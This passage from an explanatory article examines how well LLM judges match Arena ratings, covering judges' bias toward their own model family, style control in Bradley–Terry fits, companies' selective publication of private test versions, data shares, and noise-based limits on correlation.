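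The judges may simply favor familiar text. Each judge's token probabilities were about twice as high for its own family's answers as for other families' answers, and accounting for this reduced the measured effect by 61%. The exact size may not carry over to stronger judges, since these were small, older models that changed their choice in 55% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped.

Some apparent self-preference is not bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the raw scores ten recent judges gave their own answers with those they gave other models' answers. GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 points higher and Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower, but the apparent self-preference disappeared once the study controlled for other differences. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that a judge may pick its own wrong answer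 just because the question is hard. A fair test compares how often it does so with how often it picks an equally wrong answer from an equally capable model.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias.

With a single judge, no regression on its verdicts can separate a model's real strength from the bonus the judge gives to models in its own family. Every comparison that involves the favored model includes the same bonus, so the regression adds it to the model's rating. Calibration could remove the bonus, but only with human votes on that particular model, and the judge is meant to make collecting those votes unnecessary.

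Using judges from several model families makes it possible to correct for leniency towards a judge's own family. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 judge one another's answers. Its regression includes a term for whether the judge and the answer come from the same family. The judges were modestly lenient towards their own families, and the adjusted estimates account for this.

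A simpler option is to combine two judges. With GPT-4-Turbo as Arena-Hard's only judge, OpenAI's models ranked 0.6 places higher on average than voters placed them, and Anthropic's ranked 0.8 places lower. With Gemini 1.5 Pro added as a second judge, OpenAI's models ranked 0.4 places too low and Anthropic's 0.4 places too high. This is weak evidence because only nine models were involved, and the second judge may also favor models from its own family.

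## How good a yardstick is the arena rating?

A judge whose scores matched arena ratings perfectly would rank models just as arena voters do. Whether that makes it a good judge depends on what the voters reward and how accurately the ratings reflect it.

### What a vote measures

Arena voters are self-selected, and they don't have to check facts before voting. Arena describes them as ranging from AI enthusiasts and students to researchers and developers.

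Arena users' questions are not a balanced sample of what people might ask a chatbot. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical audit of the arena, cites a sample of 33,000 arena conversations that had dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. The mix also changes over time. Non-English prompts rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

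Voters respond to tone as well as content. Arena had a language model classify the tone of answers and found that very positive ones beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones slightly more than half the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them.

Factual errors may lower arena ratings less than they should. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers, and found that the ratings were lenient towards factual errors.

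A rating also averages over people who want different things. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, computed separate rankings for 115 active arena users. The Spearman correlation between these rankings and the overall ranking averaged 0.43 using Elo and only 0.04 using the Bradley–Terry model.

Much of that gap is probably noise. These users asked 59 different questions on average, which gives each of 20 models only about six battles per user. With so few votes, even a user with perfectly average preferences would get an unreliable ranking, and a model that wins all its battles has no finite Bradley–Terry strength. The 0.04 is therefore weak evidence about users' tastes.

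### How style control enters the fit

With β for a model's strength, the Bradley–Terry fit with the four style terms is

$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_{\text{length}} + \gamma_2 z_{\text{lists}} + \gamma_3 z_{\text{headers}} + \gamma_4 z_{\text{bold}}$$

Each z is the relative difference between the two answers in that feature, measured in standard deviations. The fit estimates the strengths and the style coefficients γ from the same votes, and the leaderboard ranks models by strength alone.

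LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports a coefficient of 0.249 for length and coefficients between 0.019 and 0.031 for lists, headers and bold text. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival therefore gains about 43 Elo points, so it would win 56% of the time if the two models were equally strong.

The features are correlated, so each coefficient depends on which other features are in the fit. Without the length term, the coefficient for lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111, because answers with many lists also tend to be long.

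The correction dropped Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th in the overall ranking and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

Another arena's votes can give a different style correction. In the first round of RSI Arena, Huang and colleagues estimated coefficients of 0.294 for lists and 0.223 for bold text, roughly ten times the 2024 values. Their intervals are wide, but "style-controlled" ratings are clearly not adjusted by the same amount in every arena.

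Style-controlled ratings have been Arena's default since May 2025, and a reported correlation depends on whether the study used them.

According to Arena's changelog, the fit has given more weight to rarely seen battles since July 2025, and filters now remove repeated prompts and voters with anomalous patterns. The search leaderboard went back to the plain fit in August 2025 because style seemed to affect those votes differently.

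In May 2026, Arena added two more terms for the new battles that start mid-chat. One corrects for a tendency to prefer the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage of models from the company whose models wrote the earlier answers. A study that compares a judge with arena ratings should therefore give the date of the ratings as well as the version.

### Does removing style bring the ranking closer to ability?

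In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed about 137,000 decisive votes from Compar:IA, a French government arena, on 116 models. Their full statistical model included formatting, length and several measures of language.

Vocabulary variety, measured as the share of distinct words in a moving 50-word window, had one of the clearest links with winning. An answer one standard deviation above its rival on this measure had 16.8% higher odds of winning. The figure was 11.0% for bold text, 8.3% for length and 6.8% for headers. Emoji and code blocks had weaker links with winning, and lists had no significant link. For two equally strong models, 11% higher odds mean winning about 53% of the time.

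In the full fit, the link between bold text and winning was weaker in longer conversations, falling from 15.8% when users voted after one question to 3.1% when they voted after several. Users choose whether to continue, so this doesn't prove that longer chats make people ignore formatting.

Controlling for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd place to 24th. On the platform's live leaderboard, where style control also adjusts for length, GPT-5.3 ranked 47th without style control and first with it. Anyone who sees that change as an improvement because they expect GPT-5.3 to lead is relying on other evaluations.

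Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared the rankings with seven benchmarks that don't use human preferences. The table shows Spearman correlations.

| Benchmark | Models | Plain ranking | Formatting-controlled | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | −0.014 (−0.079 to 0.054) |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | −0.011 (−0.063 to 0.035) |
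| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | −0.044 (−0.223 to 0.000) |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | −0.142 (−0.485 to 0.097) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | −0.049 (−0.367 to 0.209) |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | −0.014 (−0.149 to 0.073) |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | −0.036 (−0.314 to 0.199) |

All seven correlations fell, but every interval includes zero. The falls are also weaker evidence than seven independent tests would be, because the benchmarks share many models and the same two rankings.

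If the falls are real, the likely reason is that better models also structure their answers more clearly. A model's average use of formatting correlated at 0.60 with its plain rating. Some of that correlation may come from voters rewarding decoration, and some from the clear organization that is part of a good answer. Style control removes both effects, and these data can't separate them.

The comparison also leaves out some of the models that moved most, because the Epoch index has no matching score for GPT-5.3 or for the Mistral Medium version that fell from 2nd to 28th on the live leaderboard. Most of these benchmarks test maths, science or programming, so a ranking could agree with them less and still be better at identifying clear, helpful writing.

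Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side. They also suggest an experiment that randomly varies the formatting of otherwise identical answers to find out whether formatting itself wins votes.

### Private tests and unequal data

Companies can influence their ratings by testing private versions of a model in the arena and choosing which to release. Arena published scores only for released versions. Singh and colleagues, many of whom work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, examined data on 2 million battles. They found 27 private versions from Meta in the arena shortly before Meta released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March 2025.

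Picking the highest-scoring version helps partly because it may really be the one voters like best. The rest is luck. Suppose 27 identical versions each receive 1,000 decisive votes against equally strong opponents with known ratings. The standard error of each rating is then

$$\frac{400}{\ln 10} \times \frac{2}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx 11 \text{ points}$$

The highest of 27 normally distributed results lies about two standard errors above the average, so the winner's rating would be about 22 points too high. It would then appear to win 53% of votes against equally good models.

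In its reply, Arena estimated the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula gives a similar 14 points. Singh and colleagues had simulated larger gains, but Arena objected that the size of those gains depended on an arbitrarily chosen spread between the versions.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena correctly answered that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. But a company that can publish only the higher score benefits from that noise.

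New votes after the release reduce the effect of luck. If the fit includes the 1,000 early votes and 2,000 new ones, the 22-point bonus shrinks to about 7. New votes don't remove the real advantage of choosing the version voters like best, whether or not that version is better for other purposes.

The larger companies also received more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of the arena's data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. Much of this dispute is about labels, because the paper counts fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%, and adding them to the open-weight models gives 38.6%.

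Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, varying only the share of arena data in the training set, to see how much that data helps.

| Arena data in training | Win rate against Llama-3.1-8B on Arena-Hard's prompts | MMLU (exam questions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena pointed out that a judge model, not human voters, produced these win rates. The experiment doesn't show how much the models' arena ratings would rise, but it does show that training on arena data can greatly raise the scores a judge gives without improving exam results. If models trained this way also get more human votes, judge scores and arena ratings could rise together and stay highly correlated while the models improve little at anything else.

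### What has changed since

Another dispute in April 2025 concerned a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customized to win votes. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made the customization clearer. Willison also criticizes Arena's first response to *The Leaderboard Illusion* for not addressing the selective publication of scores.

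Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the platform's current policy, adopts only some of the changes that Singh and colleagues recommended.

| Recommendation | Current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every private version | Companies receive these results privately |
| Set a strict limit, such as three versions at a time | Several versions allowed, with no fixed number |
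| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such quota |
| Sample pairs according to uncertainty | Usually uniform sampling of public models, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | Public list |

Since September 2025, the leaderboard has marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release. A company that has a score published before release must also confirm in writing that it will release the same model. The April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, mentioned extra battles for new and leading models, but the current version does not.

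A retired model's votes come from older prompts, and giving rare battles more weight can't show how that model would handle the questions users ask now. The list of retired models therefore helps anyone comparing a judge with the arena. Arena officially listed only 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had nearly stopped appearing in battles.

### The ceiling set by noise

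Even a perfect judge can't correlate perfectly with noisy ratings. The reliability of a set of ratings is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between models:

$$\text{reliability} = 1 - \frac{\text{error variance}}{\text{variance of the ratings}}$$

The judge's scores have a reliability too, since another sample of prompts would give slightly different averages. If the two sets of errors are independent, the highest correlation to expect is

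$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\text{reliability of judge} \times \text{reliability of arena}}$$

LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, an announcement of the platform's ranking software, gives the ratings and error variances of ten leading models from a 2025 dataset. The ratings have a variance of 338 and an average error variance of 24, so their reliability is 1 − 24/338, or 0.93. For a judge with no noise, the expected correlation with these ratings is at most √0.93, or 0.96. If the judge's own reliability is 0.90, the maximum falls to √(0.93 × 0.90), or 0.91.

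Much of that reliability comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which leads the next model by 26 points. The other nine ratings have a variance of only 137. Excluding Gemini 2.5 Pro lowers the reliability to 0.81 and the highest correlation a noise-free judge could reach to 0.90.

The ceiling on the correlation is even lower in a small arena. In RSI Arena's second round, the plain ratings had a standard deviation of 47 points and a typical margin of error of about 45, which corresponds to a standard error of 23. That gives a reliability of about 0.76 and a ceiling of 0.87, so WildBench's Pearson correlation of 0.70 in that round is closer to the best possible result than it looks. In the first round, where the models differed more, the ceiling was about 0.97 and the correlation was 0.86.

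These ceilings hold only on average, so a small sample of models can exceed them by luck. They also account only for random error. If voters consistently favor bold text, that preference makes the ratings look reliable, whether or not it has anything to do with quality.

### Who is wrong when they disagree?

When a judge and the voters disagree by more than noise can explain, the judge may be missing something people value, or it may be catching errors that voters overlooked. Both lower the correlation equally, so the correlation alone can't distinguish them.

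Voters usually wrote the question, so they know what they wanted better than a judge does. If someone asks for a funny birthday poem and prefers the second of two, a judge that prefers the first is wrong, because only that person's opinion matters here. Disagreements about tone, clarity or taste therefore usually count against the judge.

Disagreements about facts are different because voters often can't tell which answer is right. Someone who asks a medical question, for example, may choose the clearer answer. DSArena's users often chose reports with better charts over ones the judges considered more correct, perhaps for the same reason.

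But judges can also be distracted by style. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. Agreement between a judge and a voter can therefore be misleading, because both may prefer a wrong answer that is confident and well formatted.

Deciding between the two explanations requires evidence other than votes. In *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, Frick, Li and colleagues test judges on 16,038 pairs of arena answers with human preferences and on 2,555 prompts whose answers have known correctness. A judge that does well on correctness but poorly on preferences may be noticing errors that voters miss, while one that does poorly on both is probably unreliable.

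If there is no answer key, a developer can give experts a sample of the disputed answers and time to check the facts, without telling them which answer the judge or the voters chose.
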